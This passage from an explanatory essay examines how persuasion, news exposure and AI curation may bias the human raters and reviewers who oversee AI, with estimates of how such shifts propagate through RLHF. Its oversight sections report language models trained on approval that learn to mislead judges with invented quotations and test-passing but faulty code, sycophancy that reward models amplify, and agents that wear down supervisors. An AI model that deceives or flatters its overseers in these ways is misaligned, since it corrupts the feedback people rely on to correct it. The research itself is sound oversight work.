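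The design also makes persistence hard to judge. Because the first rating determined the direction of persuasion, ratings would move somewhat back towards the middle even without a chatbot. A person who rates an act 8 on an unusually stern day will probably rate it lower next time. The researchers checked for this using acts that participants had rated above 5 and not discussed. Those ratings did not change immediately, which suggests that the immediate shift was real. By the follow-up, however, they had fallen significantly more than the ratings in the lenient condition fell over the same period. The gap between the undiscussed acts and the lenient condition therefore narrowed during the two weeks, which looks more like the effect decaying than growing.

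Thinking about the act for five minutes could soften an extreme first reaction even without persuasion, and the neutral conversations did not control for this either. After two weeks, no overall effect remained on judgements of how much punishment the person deserved. The study is still relevant because rating how bad something is on a scale is closer to a safety rater's work than agreeing with a tax policy is. But it is too small to outweigh the much larger experiments that found substantial decay.

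### Why one half-life does not fit

A half-life is the time it takes for half of an effect to disappear. If it stays constant, then after t months

share left = (1/2)^(t/h)

where h is the half-life in months. The two follow-ups of political conversations imply very different half-lives:

- If 40% is left after one month, the half-life is about 23 days. After ten months only 0.01% would be left, so a shift of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about 0.001. The actual figure was 1.9.
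- If 14% is left after ten months, the half-life is about three and a half months. After one month 82% should be left, but the actual figure was 36–42%.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain this mismatch. Even if the true effect after ten months were 0.4 points, the bottom of the confidence interval, a constant half-life would still leave about 71% of the initial effect after one month.

The results make more sense if most of the effect fades quickly and the rest slowly. The remaining effect would have a half-life of about six months, since it fell from 40% after one month to 14% after ten. The effect of the opinion articles followed a similar pattern, dropping fast in the first ten days and changing little after that.

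*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* discusses several reasons why effects might fade. Right after reading an argument, people may give the answer they think the researchers want. They may also forget the information or come across opposing arguments in the following weeks. The wish to please the researchers could disappear within days, while forgetting and counterarguments may take longer to weaken an effect. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is unlikely to come only from that wish.

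The six-month figure is only a rough guide, because it combines two projects that used different models, issues and participants. Some people in the later project also answered after only about five months. Each project surveyed people only once after their conversations, so neither fully tracked how the effect faded over time. For an overseer, timing matters most in the first few weeks. An official who discusses a bill with a persuasive chatbot may feel the full effect if the vote is later that day, but may have lost more than half of it if the vote is a month away.

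### One conversation and continued exposure

Decay rates describe what happens after exposure stops, but many people's exposure to AI does not stop. Perry's gain from the Texas adverts depended on their staying on the air and vanished within a week of their ending. While they ran, however, polls would have shown a steady gain that looked like a permanent change in voters' minds.

A curated feed could sustain a shift in opinion in the same way, by renewing it faster than it fades. On X, the accounts that people followed because of the algorithm may have kept renewing the shift even after those people left the algorithmic feed. A lasting shift therefore doesn't prove that any single message has a lasting effect, and a daily user's opinions may not recover even if the effect of one conversation fades quickly.

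Part of the effect left after ten months could also come from what participants read or heard later, since the conversation might have interested them in the issue. The randomised comparison includes this later influence but can't separate it from memory of the conversation.

A separate question is whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. For *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) collected data from 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations with the same model about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each session, participants reported how much their opinion had changed. The study had no comparison group of people who did not talk to a chatbot. The dataset also includes only people who completed all four sessions, a minority of those who registered.

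### From paid conversations to oversight

Researchers instructed the chatbots in the political experiments to persuade. A chatbot that an official consults about a medical device normally has no such instruction, and it may err in different directions on different questions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which ordinary exchanges with chatbots also shifted political views, but the 12.9 points come from chatbots prompted to persuade, so they should not be used as an estimate for everyday use.

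The researchers also paid people to take part. In the contests with human persuaders, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and was about an issue that someone else had chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such attention is hard to get outside a paid survey. A rater who asks a chatbot for a recipe will not normally read 37 claims about immigration policy. But an official may willingly spend an afternoon with a chatbot that helps her analyse a bill, and she may trust it more than a stranger in an online study.

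Professional knowledge seems to reduce persuasion without preventing it. Coppock and colleagues gave four of their opinion articles to 2,181 people who worked in or around policy, including congressional staff, journalists and think-tank scholars. The articles shifted these professionals' views by 0.28 SD on average, about half the 0.58 SD shift among the online workers. Of all the groups in these experiments, the professionals most resemble officials who regulate AI. But they were the small minority who answered an emailed invitation, and they spent less time reading. An article also may not have the same effect as a conversation.

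The overseer's task differs too. Most participants gave an opinion on a policy, and the only evidence in front of them was what their partner had written. A rater has written instructions and can read the answer she is scoring, which may protect her from a general change in outlook. She has less protection if the chatbot under review can also explain and defend its answers, because every extra claim would bear directly on the rating. None of these experiments tested that situation. Researchers could test it by letting a chatbot discuss its answers with randomly chosen raters and comparing their scores with the results of an independent check.

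## Studies of the people who rate and check AI outputs

The protection that instructions and practice give people who judge AI at work depends partly on how firm their initial judgements are. Recent studies suggest that raters are often not firmly committed to their choices, and that people who check an AI system's answers rely heavily on that system.

### Raters who defended an answer they had rejected

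In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people online for what looked like ordinary rating work. Each person read 20 conversations, saw two possible AI replies to each, and picked the better one. After ten of the 20 choices, a new page showed the chosen reply again and asked for a written reason, except that four of these pages instead showed the reply the person had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

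Psychologists call the failure to notice such a switch choice blindness. In the original 2005 experiment, which used photographs of faces, participants immediately noticed only 13% of the switches. Wu's raters objected to 18 of 200, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 raters never objected at all. Their written reasons varied:

| What the rater wrote | Share of switched choices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An objection | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
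| A reason that fitted the reply they had really chosen | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus's plans, found only in the chosen reply |
| A reason that fitted the reply they had rejected | 21.0% | Praise for a clear list of steps, found only in the rejected reply |
| Vague praise that could fit either reply | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

In one conversation about why people call Lucifer the morning star, a rater chose a reply that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

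Raters did not object to 91% of the switches, but they were fooled by fewer than that. Only 21% of the reasons they wrote clearly defended a choice they had not made. A third described their real choice, perhaps because they were writing from memory and barely looked at the page. Some raters probably noticed a switch and kept quiet, since nine who never objected described it in a questionnaire afterwards. The page also hid the other reply, whereas professional rating platforms often keep both visible.

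Wu's experiment shows that a rater's written reason is weak evidence of a considered preference. When raters did not notice that their choice had been switched, the reasons they gave for the switched choice were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. A developer who asked for explanations as a quality check would probably have accepted most of them. The experiment does not show that the labels developers collect are wrong, because the raters had made their real choices before the switch and nobody switches raters' choices in ordinary work.

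### What reversed labels did to reward models

In a separate experiment, Wu took 160,800 human comparisons from a public dataset, reversed some of the labels at random and trained two small reward models on the altered data. Wu chose the shares of labels to reverse and did not take them from the experiment with raters. The table gives results for the smaller model.

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy on new comparisons | New comparisons on which the model changed sides |
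|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 pp | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 pp | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 pp | 44% |

Accuracy measures only which of two answers gets the higher score, so it can stay fairly steady while the gap between the scores shrinks. The gap halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. A developer who monitored only accuracy could miss much of the damage from the reversed labels.

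Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the labels were reversed, a model trained on the original labels scored the picks no higher than randomly chosen answers. This is unsurprising, because labels carry no information once half of them are reversed at random. More worryingly, the corrupted model gave its picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from, so its scores gave no sign of the problem.

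The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on the clearest comparisons, the smaller model changed its choice on 23% of new comparisons. Reversing the 30% on the closest comparisons instead raised this to 40%, nearly as high as when half of all labels were wrong. A slight change in a rater's outlook is also most likely to change their choice when the comparison is close.

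Even so, the experiment is a poor guide to what would happen if raters all got the same news. Random reversals weaken the signal in every direction, but raters influenced by the same news would tend to agree with one another, so the gap between scores might not shrink at all.

### Ratings that may not record a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether a rating records a preference before deciding how to combine it with other ratings. They divide ratings into four classes. Each example below comes from one person's scores on a 100-point scale.

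| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view but has to answer | 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 100 and 0 for the harmfulness of two requests, worded differently, for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the task or the answer | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's message |
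| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may be unsettled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person |

In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater gave identical replies scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine preference. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, they compared ratings of three pairs of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. About 71% of raters' scores differed by 15 points or less within a pair, and 17% differed by more than 30.

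When the researchers removed the less consistent raters, the majority view of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

The classification partly follows from the definitions. The researchers count inconsistent ratings of greetings as non-attitudes because a greeting gives people little to have a view about, but they cannot observe what a rater was thinking. A simpler explanation is that raters were not paying attention, though Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among those who passed attention checks.

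An unstable preference can also be informative. A rater who prefers answer A three times out of four has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. They object to treating these preferences the same as non-attitudes, which carry no information about values, or ratings that depend on the wording of a prompt. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences between clearly good and clearly bad answers, and that nobody knows how common the problem is in RLHF data generally.

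Consistency checks also miss differences in how raters interpret an instruction. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each could apply that meaning consistently for years. A developer might mistakenly attribute their disagreement to different values.

### Why weakly held views should be easiest to move

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that people hold a mix of considerations about an issue and answer questions about it using those that come to mind. Someone whose considerations nearly all favor one side will give much the same answer whatever she has just read, but if they are more evenly split, recent news can move her answer in either direction.

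If news coverage makes one kind of answer more attractive, raising its score by 0.2 relative to its rival's, then under the Bradley–Terry formula an even split among raters becomes 55 to 45. If 95% of raters already preferred that answer, the same increase raises their share only to about 96%.

Non-attitudes may be less likely to cause shared error, because news gives people no particular reason to score a greeting higher or lower. News can more easily influence constructed preferences, especially on subjects it covers, such as chatbots' advice to teenagers. It could also change how raters interpret their instructions. After many stories about lonely users, more raters might take "helpful" to mean supportive.

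No known study has tested whether media change raters' weak views more than their firm ones, and the evidence from the general public is mixed. In Xu and colleagues' search experiment, benefit summaries had a larger effect on people who were unfamiliar with the topic, but harm summaries did not.

Wu made a related comparison with language models as judges. After a model had chosen between two answers, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Models were more likely to go along with the false claim when their preference was weak. As a rough measure, Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human label. The article does not report the same comparison for human raters.

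The models were not a safe replacement for people either. Nine of the 15 accepted the false account of their choice at most 1.5% of the time. But when Wu described the choice correctly and urged the models to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

### Checking an AI that is usually right

Reviewers who check facts, unlike raters who express preferences, judge answers that are right or wrong. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on such checking. The experiments are part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

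In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. They guessed first, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, typically about seven minutes, and answered again. They could not look anything up. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the AI's own 75%.

Each participant had four questions, and the AI had gotten exactly one of them wrong when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the AI had gotten wrong, or 38%. Based on the overall figure, they got about 82% of the others right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI had changed to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants had noticed a contradiction in its answers, worked out the right answer by questioning it in different ways, or both.

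Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. They moved less towards the AI's answer and did better when it was wrong, though the researchers had not planned the second comparison. Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly more than the other participants'.

The second experiment gave people better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK answered 48 questions each. For every question, they read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up. Average accuracy was 74% without the list and 73% with it.

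A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers, and they also averaged 73%. But their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 among people who saw only the AI's answers. The two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. The two worst scored 50% and 58%. This is what one would expect if the AI's answers led people towards the same successes and mistakes, but the evidence is only suggestive because the group was tiny and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random.

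Such a difference would matter for a panel even if average accuracy were the same. If nine people are each right 73% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority verdict is right about 93% of the time. If all nine adopt the answers of an AI that is right 75% of the time, the verdict is right only 75% of the time. Real researchers share some mistakes even without AI, because hard questions mislead many people, so their advantage would be smaller.

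Participants also became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when that answer was wrong. This was true even of the 39 people promised $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who confirmed one claim in the AI's explanation may have trusted the rest more. However, the web pages could have misled anyone who researched those questions. Randomly assigning some participants to do their research before seeing the AI's answer would help separate these explanations.

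In the version published in March 2026, Recchia and colleagues warn that their null results apply only to the simple methods they tested and are weak evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight in general. The AI models they used were also old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes that a non-expert can catch by asking the same question twice.

### Knowledge that the AI does not have

These results seem to conflict with a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data to find out why. On factual exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

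Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. If people had succeeded by cross-examining the model, longer conversations should have helped, but they did not. This evidence is indirect, because hard questions may lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also did not appear in questions about a long text, where people did better with the model for some other reason.

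An example shows why the simple strategy works and when it stops working. Suppose an AI gets 75 of 100 questions right, and a reviewer knows 20 of the answers herself:

- If the AI is wrong on five of her 20, she corrects those five and together they get 80 right.
- If the AI already knows all 20, she adds nothing and they get 75 right.
- If she learned about those five subjects from sources with the same errors as the AI, she confidently gives the wrong answers and they again get only 75 right.

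The reviewer's contribution thus depends on knowing things that the AI gets wrong. There are fewer such things as models improve, and she could know fewer of them if the AI that curates her information shares the errors of the system she reviews. Both losses would be hard for her to notice, because she would agree with the AI more often and feel surer of her answers.

This consequence is an inference, since Recchia and colleagues did not vary what participants had read beforehand. It also depends on the kind of knowledge. A radiologist learns to spot tumours through training and thousands of scans, so a news feed is unlikely to damage that ability. Knowledge of how AI systems fail is more vulnerable, because one person sees few failures first-hand and hears about most others through the media. AI curation can also add to this knowledge, for example by showing a reviewer a report she would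 otherwise have missed about a failure in another country.

### Training on approval and convincing mistakes

Carroll and colleagues' formal model implies that a system trained on people's approval has an incentive to influence their judgement. In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported experimental evidence of something similar in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF. The 35 people judging answers had three minutes for each, and the ten students judging programs had ten minutes for each.

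RLHF made the outputs more convincing but hardly more correct. After RLHF, people accepted 70% of wrong answers in one version of the story task, up from 47%, and 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. Some models had learned to invent supporting quotations or to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). They found that the code cut the stories so short during training that the model could not have worked out the right answer in about 87% of cases. The reward model did not receive the story at all. When they supplied the full stories, used a newer language model and made some smaller changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward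 at the expense of correctness.

The 2024 figures are therefore poor estimates of the effects of ordinary RLHF. However, the critics reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward model's limited information was intentional, because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either.

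A reward model that has no access to the story is flawed because it can reward only how good an argument sounds. An overseer whose only source of facts is the AI's own explanation is in much the same position.

### Whether supervising agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at it. These agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files or making payments, and ask a person to approve some of the steps. Faced with long, fast-changing records and frequent requests, the person stops reading closely and gradually loses the skills needed to step in. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial automation, where operators get less practice at handling rare failures as machines do more of the work.

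They also describe how this could affect training. A tired supervisor might approve a plan because its summary reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training favours confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes supervisors less likely to read carefully next time.

This position paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment. Perhaps the best objection to its argument is that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust.

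The paper's answer shows that the task is harder, but not that supervisors get worse at it over time. Some of the evidence it cites is about people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays, and some consists of software developers' accounts of their own boredom. A direct test would plant known errors in agents' work and compare how many of them supervisors catch in their first week and after six months. The paper recommends planting errors to monitor attention, but does not report such a comparison.

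Tiredness alone also does not cost a supervisor her independence. Relying on the agent's own summaries does, if they determine which errors she misses.

### The missing experiment on raters' media exposure

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people who rate AI outputs to different information diets and then compares their ratings. Studies of raters measure how stable or accurate their judgements are, while media experiments measure political opinions, priorities or beliefs.

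The closest experiment, reported in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024), tested professional content moderators, who decide which posts to remove from online platforms. The 199 participants worked for the outsourcing company TaskUs, mostly in India and the Philippines. They rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, did an unrelated task, and then judged the accuracy of the same headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. The difference was similar for true and false headlines.

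The effect was about as large as among members of the public in the two countries, so professional experience gave no obvious protection. In a second experiment with 239 moderators, which tested a remedy, some judged the headlines' accuracy rather than their interest when they first saw them. For them, repetition no longer made false headlines seem truer. People scrolling through a feed are usually looking for something interesting, which is closer to the condition in which repetition had an effect.

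However, the moderators judged news headlines rather than AI outputs, saw each repeated headline only once before judging it, and did both tasks in the same session. The experiment shows that recent exposure can shift a professional's judgement of the same claim, but it did not test whether weeks of news about one subject would change how a rater scores an answer about it.

Research on juries comes closer to the missing design, because jurors, like raters, work from instructions and evidence. In *Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity*, Ruva, Guenther and Yarbrough had mock jurors read news articles that were hostile to a defendant, favourable to the defendant, or unrelated to the case. A week later, the jurors watched a video of the murder trial. Both kinds of slanted coverage affected their verdicts and how credible they found the defendant. In *Your Bias is Rubbing Off on Me*, Ruva and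 Coy found a similar pattern among 495 mock jurors. Before deliberating, those who had read coverage hostile to the defendant were the most likely to convict, and those who had read coverage hostile to the prosecution were the least likely.

*The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a meta-analysis of 98 such effects, found that publicity can shift judgements in either direction. The size of the effect depended on study features such as the type of crime and what the comparison group had read. Jon Bruschke, a communication researcher, argues in Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity* that claims of a strong effect are massively overstated.

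Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over fully to raters. The articles were about the defendant the jurors later judged. The equivalent for a rater would be news about the chatbot she is scoring, but most of the news raters see is about other things. Raters also make many quick choices rather than giving one verdict after a long trial, so they have less time to recall old news or to reconsider.

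An experiment on raters could combine the designs of the jury and feed studies. Researchers would have raters score a set of AI answers, randomly vary which feeds they see for several weeks, and then have them score a comparable set. Only some of the answers should concern subjects that the altered feeds cover, to show whether any shift is specific to those subjects. Some should have a known correct verdict, to show whether the altered feeds made raters better or worse informed. The researchers could then train a reward model on each group's ratings and compare which answers the two models score higher.

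The main obstacle is probably size. Lin and colleagues could work with a few hundred people because each moderator judged both repeated and new headlines. A comparison of two diets needs separate groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD at the usual 5% significance level, with one overall score per rater, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 raters

That is roughly 3,100 in all, or 13 times as many as in the larger experiment with moderators. Scores from before the change would reduce the number, because researchers could use them to subtract lasting differences between raters, but dropouts and people who ignore their assigned feed would increase it.

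## An estimate of how far human judgements are shifted

Findings on the separate links between overseers' information diets and their ratings allow a rough estimate of the whole effect. The estimate below comes from no published source. It multiplies three numbers:

average shift = p × k × b

- p is the share of overseers who use a slanted source.
- b is the effect of that source on its users' attitudes, in SD.
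- k is the fraction of that effect that carries over to the judgement in hand, such as a rating of a chatbot's answer.

If half of a group of raters use a feed that moves attitudes by 0.1 SD, and 40% of that effect carries over to their ratings, the group's average rating shifts by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02 SD. This average contamination is relative to the comparison information diet in the experiment that supplied b, the feed's effect on attitudes.

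The closest published calculation, in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), is about raters who come to prefer more comforting answers because they work under distressing conditions. It multiplies the share of ratings made under such conditions by the change in how often raters choose the comforting answer. If 20% of ratings are made under these conditions and those raters choose the comforting answer 15 percentage points more often, the overall rate rises by 3 points. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration and say that nobody has measured the real ones.

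### Values for exposure and effect

The main value for b is 0.12 SD, the effect of switching on X's algorithmic feed. The estimate uses three values for p: 100%, for a group whose members all use the same feed; 54%, the share of people who get news from social media or video networks; and 10%, the share who get news from chatbots.

These pairings probably overstate the shift for a typical group. Using 54% means assuming that every network has the same effect as X and that the slant runs the same way for every user. Gauthier and colleagues excluded people who use X irregularly and expect smaller effects among them. Using 10% means applying an effect measured on a feed to chatbots, for which the true effect could be larger or smaller.

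### How much of the effect carries over

Nobody has measured k. Research on political beliefs suggests that it could be low, because changing one opinion often leaves related opinions unchanged. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, ran survey experiments with members of the public and political elites. Even among people whose opinions on different issues normally went together, changing one attitude did not necessarily change the others. *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems* describes an experiment in which 2,414 Americans read facts about income inequality and social mobility. The facts had large effects on the beliefs they addressed but none on more peripheral ones. In the X experiment, too, opinions on policy and current news moved while partisanship did not.

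The search experiment by Xu and colleagues gives some idea of carry-over within a single topic. Policy support moved 17% as far as attitudes did after a benefit summary and 87% as far after a harm summary. For intentions, the figures were 35% and 79%. These ratios don't measure k, because the summary may have influenced policy support directly, and the effects behind the 17% and 35% figures were not statistically significant. The ratios also compare two questions about the same topic, such as raw milk, whereas news about immigration and a rating of a chatbot's medical advice are much less closely related.

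On the other hand, k could exceed 1. Many people hold firm opinions about Donald Trump, while a rater may form a view of two chatbot replies in under a minute, so the same news could move the rating by more SDs than it moves opinions of Trump. Carry-over should also be high when an answer is about the belief that the news changed. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a rater who shares a user's misconception may favour the reply that agrees with it over the one that corrects it.

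The estimate therefore uses k = 1, k = 0.3 and k = 0. The middle value is only a guess.

### When more raters stop helping

If raters' scores have a spread of 1 SD and their errors are independent, the average of n raters is typically off by 1/√n SD. The shared shift stays the same however many raters there are. The two are equal when

n = 1/(p × k × b)²

The table shows the average shift for each combination and, in brackets, the number of raters needed to reduce random error to the same size.

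| Overseers exposed | k = 1 | k = 0.3 | k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 SD (70 raters) | 0.036 SD (770) | 0 |
| 54% | 0.065 SD (240) | 0.019 SD (2,600) | 0 |
| 10% | 0.012 SD (6,900) | 0.0036 SD (77,000) | 0 |

Beyond that number, extra raters barely help. For example, if harm ratings on a 100-point scale have an SD of 20, all the raters use the feed and k is 1, the shared shift is 2.4 points. With 70 raters, random error is also about 2.4 points, so the typical total error is 3.4. Hiring 700 raters reduces the total to 2.5 points, and hiring 7,000 reduces it to 2.4. If only 10% of raters use the feed, the shared shift is 0.24 points, and a developer can keep improving the average by adding raters until their number is much larger.

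These thresholds are numbers of independent raters. Raters who work for the same contractor, in the same city and on the same schedule may make similar errors for reasons unrelated to media. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 raters in groups of 200, where the errors within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Such a workforce is only as precise as 48 independent raters, so its random error would still be larger than a shift of 0.12 SD. The correlation is again illustrative. If real workforces are like this, media influence is just as large but makes up less of their total error than the table suggests.

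### From a shifted rating to a different choice

Most RLHF data consist of choices between two answers. In a normal (probit) choice model, a rater's sense of how much better answer A is than answer B equals a true margin m plus random variation with an SD of 1. She picks A when the sum is positive, so

chance of choosing A = Φ(m)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. A media effect adds to m or subtracts from it.

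- In an even choice, m is 0 and raters pick A 50% of the time. A shift of 0.12 SD towards A raises this to 54.8%.
- In a clear choice with m = 1.5, raters pick A 93.3% of the time. A shift of 0.12 SD against A lowers this to 91.6%.

With k = 0.3, the even choice moves from 50% to 51.4%. If only 54% of raters use the feed, it moves to 52.6% with k = 1 and to 50.8% with k = 0.3.

A majority vote does not correct a shift in a close choice. If each of 101 raters has a 54.8% chance of picking A, A wins the vote about 83% of the time. With 1,001 raters, it wins more than 99% of the time. This does no harm for a single pair of equally good answers, but if the same kind of answer wins thousands of close comparisons, the reward model learns a preference that the raters would not have had under the comparison diet.

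### What training does with a small preference

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 54.8% preference for A gives it a reward about 0.19 higher than B's. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work out what happens next in an idealised version of RLHF. Developers usually penalise a model for departing from its earlier behaviour. If λ is the strength of that penalty and Δr is the change in the reward gap, training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by

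e^(Δr/λ)

Suppose the model would otherwise write A and B equally often. With λ = 1, a gap of 0.19 makes it write A 54.8% of the time, the same rate at which raters prefer it. With λ = 0.1, the odds of A rise to 6.8 to 1, and the model writes A 87% of the time. A weak penalty can therefore make a model strongly favour an answer that raters only slightly prefer. Both values of λ are illustrative, and the calculation assumes the two answers are otherwise equal. Differences in accuracy or clarity would often outweigh a gap of 0.19.

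Shapira and colleagues derive a more general condition. Optimisation makes a kind of answer more common when it is overrepresented among high-reward answers. They tested this on questions in which a user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. When they had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

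That experiment shows that training can strengthen a bias in rewards, but not that media caused the bias. The theory also implies that a bias hardly matters when the model already gives one kind of answer almost all the time. The change in behaviour is proportional to the product of the shares of the two kinds of answer before optimisation. If the model gives each kind half the time, the product is 0.25. If it gives one kind 99% of the time, the product is about 0.01, so the same difference in (exponentially weighted) rewards changes its behaviour much less. A model that almost always says that Paris is the capital of France will keep saying so even if its raters come to mildly prefer Lyon.

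### A change in weights with no change in scores

The calculation so far treats a media effect as a change in how good an answer seems. Salience can change a choice in another way. Suppose a rater scores two answers on privacy and usefulness:

| | Privacy | Usefulness | Total with weight 0.52 on privacy | Total with weight 0.48 on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 5 | 6.56 | 6.44 |
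| Answer B | 5 | 8 | 6.44 | 6.56 |

With the same four scores, she prefers A when privacy has a weight of 0.52 and usefulness 0.48, and B when the weights are swapped.

No experiment has measured how far a feed moves such weights, but in the X experiment, policy priorities moved by 0.11 SD. If raters' weights on privacy had an SD of 0.2, which is a guess, a shift of that size would change the average weight by about 0.02, half as much as in the example. If the average weight started at 0.52, 54% of raters would prefer A before the shift and 49.6% after it. The majority would then choose B, although only about one rater in 23 would have changed her mind.

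The weight changes which answer wins in this example because the answers are so evenly matched. If B scored 4 on privacy instead of 5, A would win with either weight. As in the choice model, salience matters mainly when the answers are close, and when one is better on the issue in the news but worse on something else.

### One exposure a month

Most overseers meet a slanted source again and again. Suppose that each exposure has the same effect, that one occurs each month, and that a fraction r of the accumulated effect survives from one month to the next. The total then approaches

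1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

times the effect of a single exposure. For conversations with chatbots, the one-month follow-up gives an r of about 39%, and the ten-month follow-up is equivalent to keeping about 83% each month. The last row of the table combines the two: 39% of an effect is left after one month, and the remainder then fades slowly enough to reach the ten-month figure.

| Retention | After 3 exposures | After 12 exposures | Long-run total |
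|---|---|---|---|
| 39% a month | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 83% a month | 2.5 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Fast fading, then slow | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The assumption that effects add up in this way cannot hold for large effects. If one conversation moved people by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, 5.7 times that effect would move them by 74 points, but someone who starts at 50 can move at most 50. Hackenburg and colleagues found a possible sign of such a ceiling within single conversations. The AI systems outdid human persuaders by 8.7 points among people who initially agreed relatively little with the AI's position, but by 3.7 points among those who already agreed relatively strongly. Repetition may also bore people, and a month gives them time to hear the other side's arguments.

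Multiplying the 0.12 SD from X by 5.7 would be a mistake for another reason. That figure is the result of seven weeks of use, so it already includes some accumulation. If the feed pushes at a steady rate and the effect fades by a constant fraction, the long-run level is

0.12 / (1 − r^1.6)

because seven weeks is about 1.6 months. This gives 0.15 SD with 39% retention and 0.45 SD with 83%. The higher figure would turn an even choice into a 67% preference. It depends on applying the retention of a conversation to a feed, which no experiment supports, so it is better read as an outer limit on this line of reasoning than as a forecast.

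### Changing the inputs

The uncertainty in b alone is wide, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21 SD for the X result. If every rater uses the feed and k is 1, the shared shift equals random error with 625 raters at the low end of that interval and with 23 at the high end. A choice that would have split 50–50 instead goes 51.6% one way at the low end and 58.3% at the high end.

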